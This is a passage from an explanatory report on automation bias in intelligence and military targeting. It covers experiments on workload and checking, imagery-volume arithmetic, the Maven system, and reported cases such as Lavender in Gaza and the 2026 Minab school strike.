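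The presence of the software clearly reduced checking, but added load did not have a similarly clear effect. *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018), by the same researchers, predicted that a heavier mental load would lead to more errors caused by automation bias. Instead, students who missed prescribing errors reported a lower load than those who caught them.

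The most likely explanation is that checking is itself work. A student who looks up each drug and compares doses will find the task more demanding than one who waits for an alert. A high workload rating can therefore mean either that someone had too much to do to check or that they were busy checking. Complex scenarios also differ from competing tasks because they make the job harder without pulling the student away to a different one, and they may even make it clearer to the student that care is needed.

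### Workload ratings in air traffic control

In one experiment, higher ratings went with more misses. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues asked 204 students to control simulated air traffic (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). The students had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on when they left, and keep them from coming too close to each other. For half of the students, automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher.

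Each student worked through three 30-minute scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. The automation missed six of these, the same six in both groups, and the student had to notice and resolve them. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the student rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10.

To predict whether a student would resolve a missed conflict, the researchers compared the average of the student's last two workload ratings before it with that student's average for the whole session. For each point above the session average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict.

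That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it applies to odds, not percentages. If a student normally resolves 80% of the conflicts that the automation misses, the odds are 4 to 1. A one-point rise in workload divides those odds by 1.75, to about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. For a student who normally resolves half of them, the same rise would lower the rate to about 36%.

The estimate was somewhat larger for students whose automation only highlighted aircraft (2.02) than for those whose automation resolved conflicts (1.51), but the researchers found no evidence that the type of automation changed the relationship. Students resolved fewer conflicts when their workload rose above their own average, but those who reported a higher workload than other students did not resolve fewer conflicts overall.

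Because the comparison is between each student's own ratings, the result can't arise just because some students are generally poor at the task or give high ratings to everything. The ratings also came about three minutes before each failure, when the aircraft involved had not yet appeared, so students weren't rating workload as high because of the conflict they were about to miss.

But the comparison can't rule out other things that changed during the session, because nobody assigned students to a higher or lower workload. Fatigue, for example, tended to rise and fall with workload, and when a student's fatigue rose by one point, they were also less likely to resolve a conflict, by a factor of 1.40. The researchers analysed each state in a separate model, so the 1.75 may include some of the effect of fatigue. Something else, such as boredom or a run of mistakes, might also make a student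 lose track of the traffic, find the work harder and later miss a conflict, without the workload having caused the miss.

The six conflicts may also have differed in difficulty. If the hardest ones happened to follow the busiest stretches of traffic, students would report high workload and then miss them, even if the workload did not cause the misses. The model allowed for differences between students but not between conflicts. Adding traffic before randomly chosen failures would deal with most of these problems.

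An earlier experiment by the same group, with 102 students using the automation that resolved conflicts, found no effect of workload, so replication is also a concern. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the higher workload in the newer experiment may have made an effect easier to detect. The results for trust also differed. In the earlier experiment, students were slower to step in after their trust had risen, but in the newer one, a one-point rise in trust made them 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict, perhaps because they had learned when the automation was likely to fail.

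Neither result shows how workload affected checking, because a student who missed a conflict may not have looked at the two aircraft, or may have looked and misjudged their paths.

### When load or fatigue did not reduce checking

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people diagnose faults with an automated aid late in a night without sleep. After losing sleep, participants used the aid more carefully and were less prone to complacency and automation bias. They may have known they were tired and tried to compensate.

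The result doesn't directly contradict the experiments on competing tasks, because sleep loss reduces what a person can do, whereas workload increases what the job demands. It does conflict with the simple view that anyone short of mental resources will stop checking. It also seems inconsistent with the association between fatigue and missed conflicts in air traffic control. But in the life-support simulation an alarm signals when to check, while in the air-traffic simulation nothing marks the moment when the automation misses a conflict. A tired person may be able to make an effort when an alarm sounds but not to stay watchful for half an hour.

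Too little work can also be a problem. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach in a simulator and reported what they were thinking about when prompted. With more automation, the pilots' minds wandered more when they had nothing to do with the system, and they didn't use the spare time to plan ahead. An analyst with reliable software and one quiet feed may therefore miss things for a different reason than a colleague with four busy feeds, and cutting her workload further wouldn't help.

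The recent paper *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* found that people could be better at recognising faked voices when exposed to a second stimulus at the same time. The participants had no machine to advise them, so the result concerns people's own judgement of open-source material, not their checking of machine outputs.

Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, report the closest laboratory imitation of intelligence work. Participants saw a coloured letter, searched for it in a cluttered picture, listened for it on several noisy radio channels, and then combined the two results with a cue about how reliable the information was. When the picture and audio were made harder to search, participants took longer, but their accuracy didn't fall significantly. With eight participants, the experiment could have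 detected only a large fall, and workload ratings barely differed between the easy and difficult versions. Participants also had no machine output to check. Still, the result suggests that people who have no deadline can respond to harder work by taking more time over it.

### What workload does that a deadline does not

Competing tasks affect whether an analyst looks at something at all, while a deadline limits how long she can spend on it once she does. Suppose an analyst watches four video feeds, and software is supposed to flag any vehicle that leaves a compound. Each departing vehicle is in view for ten seconds. If she glances at each feed every ten seconds, she will see every departure that the software misses. If other work stretches the interval to 40 seconds, she will see about one in four, even if every glance is as careful as before. This can happen when she has no deadline and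 doesn't feel rushed.

Workload should do most harm through omission errors, since a flagged item at least draws attention. The experiments broadly fit this. Performance fell most clearly when automation failed silently, as in Parasuraman and colleagues' work, and in the supervisory-control experiment people overlooked the automation's misses much more often than its false alarms. Daly's results show that a heavy workload can also make people accept more of a machine's recommendations, but they don't show that participants accepted more errors.

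Workload also tends to last longer than time pressure. A person who supervises a machine alongside other tasks for hours can get used to not checking it, as the participants who still lagged behind after their automation shut down apparently had. A heavy workload can also create time pressure later. If people take longer over each item when the work is hard, as Stevens and colleagues' participants did, a steady flow of items builds into a queue.

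Few of these experiments recorded checking directly. Karpinsky and colleagues tracked where people looked and found that they looked at the automated task less often when a competing task was harder. The supervisory-control experiment also used eye tracking, but its main eye-tracking finding was about how people divided their attention among displays, not how workload changed their looking. Lyell and colleagues recorded whether students opened an independent reference, but they varied the complexity of a single task. Reichenbach and colleagues used a simulation that logs each reading a person opens, but they varied sleep. The other experiments recorded detected failures, accepted recommendations or participants' own ratings. None of the experiments gave working intelligence analysts a second task and recorded whether they still opened the evidence behind a machine's output.

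## Data volume and the time available for each item

In the experiments, researchers set the number of items people had to assess and the time they had. In an intelligence agency, both depend on how much the sensors collect, how much of it software flags and how many analysts are on shift. The published figures are incomplete and often measure different things, but they give some idea of where people could still check machine outputs.

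### Collection and staffing

In the speech *GEOINT 2018 Symposium*, Cardillo (2018), then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the agency had taken in more than 12 million images over the previous year, or about 33,000 a day. It had used them to generate more than 50 million indexed observations, which are searchable records of what an image shows. Algorithms produced 75% of these observations. If people produced the rest, they were still recording about one observation per image in 2017.

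Cardillo also repeated a forecast that NGA would need eight million analysts to examine its imagery manually. In the earlier speech that Breaking Defense reported, this figure referred to the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next 20 years. Cardillo joked in 2018 that the agency would be about 7.999 million people short, which, taken literally, implies it had about a thousand imagery analysts.

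By 2025, NGA's software was producing "millions of detects" a day, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), a speech by the second NGA director after Cardillo. A detection is a single object that software has picked out, and one image of a car park can contain hundreds, so this figure isn't comparable with the count of images. Whitworth also said that NGA had delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2024. That is a count of deliveries through a service with over 400,000 users, many of whom can receive the same image.

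The novices in Marcum and colleagues' missile-site search spent 1.2 seconds on each item. If "millions" means two million detections a day, analysts working at that pace would need about 83 eight-hour shifts to look at one day's detections, which a large agency might manage. At a minute each, they would need nearly 4,200 shifts, which it might not. Nobody would want to check every detection, though, since a great many must be ordinary vehicles parked where they always are.

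Analysts are much further from being able to search all the imagery from scratch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, an agency would need about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365) to keep up, and Maxar has launched more satellites since.

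Staffing figures are scarcer. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA has an average of 80 to 100 people at each US combatant command (a headquarters that runs military operations in a region or a domain such as space) and up to 130 at the more active ones. These figures may include people who aren't analysts, and they exclude the commands' own staff.

Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. If their total hours stayed the same, the average time per image fell by 29%. However, the software may have saved this time on images with nothing of interest in them, so analysts could have spent as long as before on each of the others.

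For some kinds of data, people could still check every item. NGA's Maritime Safety Office, which warns ships of hazards, categorises 1,100 automated messages a day, according to Whitworth. At one minute per message, checking the categories would take about 18 hours of work a day, which two or three people could do.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 images a day, of which 50 contain a target. Software flags 200 images, 45 correctly and 155 wrongly, and misses the other five targets. Five analysts each have six hours a day to check flags. That is 1,800 minutes in total, or nine per flag, which is enough to study the raw image and look through some earlier pictures of the same place.

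If the agency received ten times as many images with the same staff and software, the software would flag 2,000 images and the analysts would have 54 seconds for each. They could still look at the raw image, since a few seconds were enough for the Israeli analysts tested by Setter and colleagues, but they would no longer have time to go through the archive for each flag.

Even at the original volume, the analysts do not have time to check all the unflagged images. Viewing the other 9,800 for a minute each would take 9,800 minutes, over five times what they have. If they spotted every target, they would still find only one for every 1,960 minutes of viewing, compared with one for every 40 minutes spent on flags. Unless missing a target would be extremely harmful, their time is better spent on other work.

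The agency can partly control the time available per flag. It could hire another 45 analysts and restore the nine minutes. It could also set a stricter threshold, so that the software flags only the images it scores as most likely to contain a target, or get better software. The last two columns of the table show one possible result of each of these.

| | Original volume | Ten times the images | Ten times, stricter threshold | Ten times, better software |
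|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images per day | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Images flagged | 200 | 2,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Targets among the flags | 45 | 450 | 350 | 450 |
| Targets missed | 5 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Minutes per flag | 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Both the stricter threshold and the better software leave analysts with 600 flags and three minutes for each, but the software misses three times as many targets with the stricter threshold. An agency that monitored only how carefully its analysts checked flags would not notice the difference. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of commission errors partly by creating more omission errors, which are harder to see.

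The analysts could also divide their time unequally. With 2,000 flags, they could spend nine minutes on each of the 100 that might lead to a strike and still have 28 seconds for each of the others.

### Unflagged images and flagged ones

Whether data volume makes unchecked acceptance the default depends on the type of output. If software screens more imagery than people could ever view, whoever set up the system has already decided that most of the images it rejects will go unchecked. Analysts never see those images, so the lack of checking isn't due to haste or complacency, and longer deadlines wouldn't help. But how much analysts check flagged items depends on staffing, thresholds and priorities, all of which an agency can change.

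*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, argues that human analysts can't process the data at the speed militaries demand, and that this drives reliance on AI. But in its fictional scenario, algorithms continually scan satellite imagery and flag only twelve sites in a month. People may not be able to view all that imagery, but a small team could spend days studying the twelve sites. If it didn't, the cause would be the speed commanders demanded, not the amount of data.

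Even if nobody checks the items a machine rejects, using the machine may still be better than what came before. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed any of the footage. For that footage, the alternative to an unchecked machine search was no search. The comparison is less favourable where the machine replaces analysts going through the imagery themselves, as Pierson says American imagery analysts still did at the start of 2026.

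It is also hard to measure how much the software misses. In the worked example at its original volume, an analyst who viewed 100 randomly chosen rejected images a day would find a missed target about once every 20 days. If an adversary's new camouflage doubled the number of misses, the analyst would need months of sampling to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

Analysts may also lose some of their skill if they see only what software selects. Arthur, Ayers and colleagues argue in *Human-On-The-Loop* that analysts who look at less imagery will become less sensitive to the subtle signs they have learned to recognise. Three of the four authors worked at NGA and the fourth at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. They support the argument by comparing analysts to London taxi drivers and people who use navigation apps, not with tests of imagery analysts. If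 they are right, leaving rejected images unchecked would eventually make analysts less able to tell when software has flagged an image wrongly.

An agency can leave a flag unchecked without accepting it. If 1,800 of 2,000 flags sit unchecked in a queue and nobody acts on them, nobody has relied on them. But if those flags go straight into a database that other people use, the agency has in effect accepted them.

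In 2018, NGA was testing software that turned images into database entries and text reports. An expert still reviewed and approved the reports, but Cardillo said that the agency would fully automate the process once it had rules for it and the accuracy was acceptable. Freedberg (2025) reported that by June 2025 NGA had a standard label for "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which warns readers that no human has worked on the product.

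Some machine outputs reach commanders without an analyst's check, openly and as a matter of policy. The label leaves the checking to a reader, who may have less time than an analyst and no access to the original image. It doesn't show how common these unchecked outputs are.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most widely quoted staffing figure concerns the Maven Smart System, the main US software for finding and managing military targets. Maven combines data from many sources on one map (179 at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS). It draws boxes around possible targets and takes each one through the steps towards approval for a strike. Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the US invasion of Iraq. Whitworth and CSIS repeat the comparison.

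The 20 people took part in exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began with simulations and ended with units firing at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise. An exercise can show how quickly a cell processes targets, but it puts no real civilians at risk, and the adversary may not try very hard to deceive anyone. The comparison also covers only staff and performance, not the number of errors or the time people spent checking.

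Much of the saving may have come from work that had little to do with judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, who said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose this meant 97 minutes of gathering and three of analysis for each target. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, an analyst can process ten targets in the time that one used to take and still analyse each for three minutes. Or she can spend the same 100 minutes on one target and analyse it for 93.

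Army leaders seem to want the extra targets. Probasco and Whitworth both describe the leaders' ambition for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each person would have 1.2 minutes per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every target. This rate is an aspiration, and many of the decisions could be easy dismissals, but few targets could get a check lasting several minutes.

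There is some evidence that Maven's users paid attention to its errors, at least during the exercises. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They could hardly have noticed this without comparing its output with what they saw or already knew. But they had ready access to the developers, which most users won't have. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025, and an official statement to Congress gave more than 50,000 a year later.

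### The tempo of strikes on Iran

Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), during the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the pace at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven.

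A thousand targets struck in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one every 4.2 minutes. These intervals measure only how often weapons struck, so they can't be used as the time available to check each target.

Armed forces prepare many targets long before they attack them. An airbase or a missile factory doesn't move, so analysts can study it for months and add it to a list, and planners can schedule a strike on it for the first night of a war. This is called *deliberate* targeting, while *dynamic* targeting deals with targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving launcher. According to CSIS, Maven also has functions for deliberate planning. A high number of strikes could therefore result from years of careful work or from very little work.

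Teams can also work on different targets at the same time. If 50 teams each handled one target at a time, a strike every 86 seconds would allow each team 72 minutes per target.

In the published totals, the average fell to about 320 targets a day after the first day, which fits the idea that the campaign opened with a list prepared in advance. But attackers have other reasons to begin with as many strikes as they can, such as surprise.

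A fast campaign can still reduce checking. Before a strike, analysts need to recheck even a target they studied carefully a year ago, in case the building has changed hands. This concern became public after the strike on a school in Minab. When a thousand prepared targets come due on the same day, analysts have to do all of these rechecks at about the same time. They have even less time with dynamic targets, because they have to do the whole check before the target moves.

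Neither Stanley nor CSIS gives the number of the 13,000 targets that software first proposed, when it proposed them, or how long anyone spent reviewing each, so readers cannot work out from these sources how much time people had. Journalists have, however, reported some review times for the Israeli campaign in Gaza.

The phrase "days into seconds" also doesn't specify which steps became faster. In a more detailed case described by the Washington Institute, Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time it takes for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That change removed a check if someone used to read each warning and hold back the doubtful ones, but not if the delay came only from people retyping and forwarding messages.

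### Who decides and who checks

Officials argue that automation handles routine work and leaves important decisions to people. Stanley recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and presents Maven as a tool that will "amplify human judgment". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video statement quoted by Newswav that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes an NGA official, Markham, who wants AI to get information to analysts in minutes instead of hours. That would speed up the work that comes before the analyst's judgement and could leave her more time to judge.

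The officials' case is strongest where analysts have kept the time that automation saved them. In Cardillo's speech, an NGA employee described Conduit, a tool that searches an average of 500 reports and puts the important entries into one-page summaries. It cut the time this took by 90%, and analysts spent much more of their time improving the summaries. This is the agency's own account of one small tool, but in this case automation led to more careful work rather than just more work. But an analyst who improves a summary hasn't necessarily checked whether the tool left out an important report.

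Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a body of members of Congress, listed witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon.

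Approval may not be enough, partly because the rules don't say what it has to involve. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the policy doesn't define judgement, so an operator could comply by merely scanning a recommendation before authorising it.

The two sides also seem to mean different things by "decision". Task & Purpose quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, who says the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the process that leads to a strike. On this view, people are in control as long as they decide whether to strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also addresses earlier judgements, such as whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. If software has already picked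 the target and estimated the harm, an officer can make the final decision without having assessed either.

The officials' claim that people make every final decision may be true even if the critics are also right. An officer who approves 60 recommendations in an hour has made 60 final decisions but may not have verified any of the recommendations. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" and notes that users can validate the software's labels on the screen, but this doesn't show that they do.

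Records of what analysts reject would help show whether they are checking properly. In the worked example, analysts who checked well would reject about 155 of every 200 flags, so if they approved nearly all of them, they clearly wouldn't be checking properly. This test is harder to apply to recommendations that have already passed several reviews, since most of those should be correct.

### Speed as a habit

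Analysts may not use all the time they have. The nine minutes per flag in the worked example are an upper limit, and an analyst might spend only one if her workplace rewards quick results. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a similar argument in *Judgment Under Tempo*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Edmondson writes that digital platforms reward work that is quick to produce and easy to take in. Over time, this can make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to withhold judgement when the evidence is thin. This results from how the platforms work, even if nobody intends it.

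If Edmondson is right, analysts who have learned to work quickly under pressure might go on doing so even after their agency gives them more time per flag by hiring more analysts or setting a better threshold. Similarly, participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation kept neglecting the gauges after the automation ended.

In the essay, Edmondson argues from professional experience and does not measure what analysts do. The argument would be hard to test by counting mistakes, because Edmondson expects these pressures only rarely to cause immediate errors. A better test would follow the same analysts for several years after they move to a new platform and record how much of the underlying evidence they open on quiet days, when neither a deadline nor a queue would explain a decline.

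## Three accounts from wartime intelligence and targeting

No armed force appears to have published records of how often its analysts check machine outputs during a war, so outsiders rely on journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous officers and officials. Three cases from the recent wars in Gaza and Iran are known in enough detail to examine. In each, people reportedly acted, or nearly acted, on information that nobody had properly checked. The evidence that they were short of time ranges from fairly good to nonexistent.

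### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine. He had interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war, it listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

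About two weeks into the war, by this account, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed wide use of the list for choosing targets, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person and approving dozens a day. Officers mainly had to confirm that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to a recording of the target's voice.

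Checking a target's sex by listening to a voice recording counts as verification, because the recording is independent evidence, but it can expose only that kind of mistake. The officers said that Lavender sometimes picked out police or civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The check would miss almost all of these errors.

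The sample was a check on the system as a whole. If its error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. The true number could have been higher. One officer said that on days with too few high-scoring names, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lower-scoring names are more likely to be wrong, so the sample's error rate would be too low for them.

The same officer recalled superiors shouting and constantly demanding more targets, which is some evidence of pressure. But the number of names didn't by itself force anyone to spend only 20 seconds on each. At that speed, ten people working ten-hour days could check the whole list in just over two days. If a proper check took half an hour, 100 people working the same hours could finish in less than three weeks. If one name in ten was wrong and the check caught nine errors in ten, they would find, on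 average, one wrong name for every five and a half hours of work. An army at war might struggle to spare 100 trained people, but in choosing whether to do so, it would be deciding how much a wrongful killing matters compared with their other work.

Policy may therefore explain the short reviews better than haste does. According to the officers, commanders knew the error rate, accepted it and told their staff not to check further. An officer who follows such an instruction isn't necessarily showing automation bias, and a lighter workload wouldn't have changed the instruction. Trust may also have played a part, since one officer had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

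The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. That could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate, since a directive doesn't show how long an examination takes or what it consists of. Neither side has published logs that would resolve the dispute, and the accounts of six people can't show how typical their experience was.

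The officers said that before the war the army used this kind of individual targeting only for senior commanders, and staff followed a long process to establish each commander's identity, role and home. Checking per person seems to have fallen sharply during the war. But the army also went from targeting a few dozen commanders to targeting tens of thousands of ordinary members, so the volume of names, the policy and the pressure all changed together.

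### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars's incident file includes an Iranian report that the first missile struck at 11.20 and a second followed soon after. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards navy buildings, which were a top target, according to The New York Times (2026).

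The number of dead remains in dispute. According to Reuters (2026), Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were. In March, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026), put the toll at 165 or more civilians. A later Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

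#### How the building stayed on the list

The school building was once part of the naval compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US target record still described the building as a military site.

An analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later chose targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

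Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the record. Senator Kaine's office wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews took place before the war, so the rush of February 2026 didn't cause the reviewers to miss the error. No published account suggests that they had a deadline.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain it either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would mean they dated from about 2019. Yet Bloomberg found that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the outdated pictures may have been recent enough to show a school. Reviewers may not have opened them, or may have checked only that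 the building was still standing. They could also have looked at the pictures without taking in what they showed, like some students in the life-support simulation.

#### The warnings

The best evidence of time pressure comes from CNN. In July, its sources said senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran despite warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats this account and reports that two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. They also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'* adds, from the same CNN report, that commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly.

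The New Arab describes the warnings as alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, that called for someone to verify the old intelligence again. These prompts to check were correct, but the commanders disregarded them and relied on the old record, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry about automation bias.

The alerts may not have been very informative about any one building. They showed only that a record was old, so a commander couldn't learn from one that the site was now a school. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same alert, it couldn't have helped anyone decide which to recheck first. According to The New Arab, analysts were unable to update all of the information before the strikes began. This suggests that the deadline was hard to meet because there were too many outdated records for the people available.

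Even so, there was probably time for a quick look at every target. If comparing a record with a recent satellite picture takes ten minutes, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one long day for about 20 people. Full vetting takes much longer but may not have been necessary here. Satellite analysis by the Associated Press found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days of the strike how the mistake had happened, and that "it was obviously old info."

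A final review may have taken place and failed. A former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that once a target is in the database, analysts may not look at it again until a strike is being considered. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, did review its targets before the war. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether it also used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

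#### Staffing and software

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the Pentagon's own investigation, citing officials involved in it. The officials named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes, without singling out AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI.

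The staffing cuts fell on the people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake. The Pentagon had reduced its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Targeting specialists were scarce even before the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

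Staff used the Maven Smart System to cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it didn't. If that expectation is why they didn't check for themselves, they made an omission error. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

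Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's, since CNN's sources say that a targeting platform did produce warnings. The two accounts could describe different software or different kinds of warning. A system might mark a record as old but not compare it with newer images to detect that a wall had gone up. Staff might also have expected Maven to make that comparison because it marked old records, although this does not appear in any published account.

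Other reporting plays down the role of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign who blamed human error. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) notes that officials considered an AI cause unlikely. Both appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg's findings, so their sources may have known less about the investigation.

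Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the cause. People, not software, entered the building in the database as military and failed to correct the entry. If Maven only displayed that record on a map, staff relied on other people's old work, and an analyst with a paper file could have made the same mistake. But if Maven proposed or prioritised the building as a target, staff accepted a machine output that rested on a false record. According to The Decoder, earlier reports credited Maven and a version of Anthropic's Claude model inside it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the published accounts establishes whether the school was one of them.

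The reported causes also differ in how much a slower schedule would have helped.

| Reported cause | When it arose | Would more time before the strike have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note sat in a tool with no link to the target database | Years before the war | Only if someone had searched that tool |
| Reviewers kept revalidating the site | Years before the war | Doubtful, since they had no known deadline |
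| The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff | Before the war | Somewhat, though few people remained to use it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old records | Shortly before the war | Probably |
| Staff expected Maven to catch inconsistencies | Shortly before the war | Only if they had realised they needed to look |

People without a deadline had already missed the mistake several times, and time pressure probably removed the last good chance to catch it. A US official similarly told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

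#### The missing official findings

According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had shown within a week of the strike that the US was responsible. In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

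Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, then told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson still described the incident as under investigation. The Pentagon does not appear to have released any findings since. Erfan mentions a UN finding that the strike was probably a war crime, but that finding addresses legal responsibility, not how much anyone checked.

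Lawmakers also asked whether a person had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Without an answer, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether someone checked badly, checked the wrong thing or didn't check at all.

The secrecy may also have affected later checking. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon also had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Either way, analysts had less feedback on how reliable the records were.

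### The report about a Chinese ship

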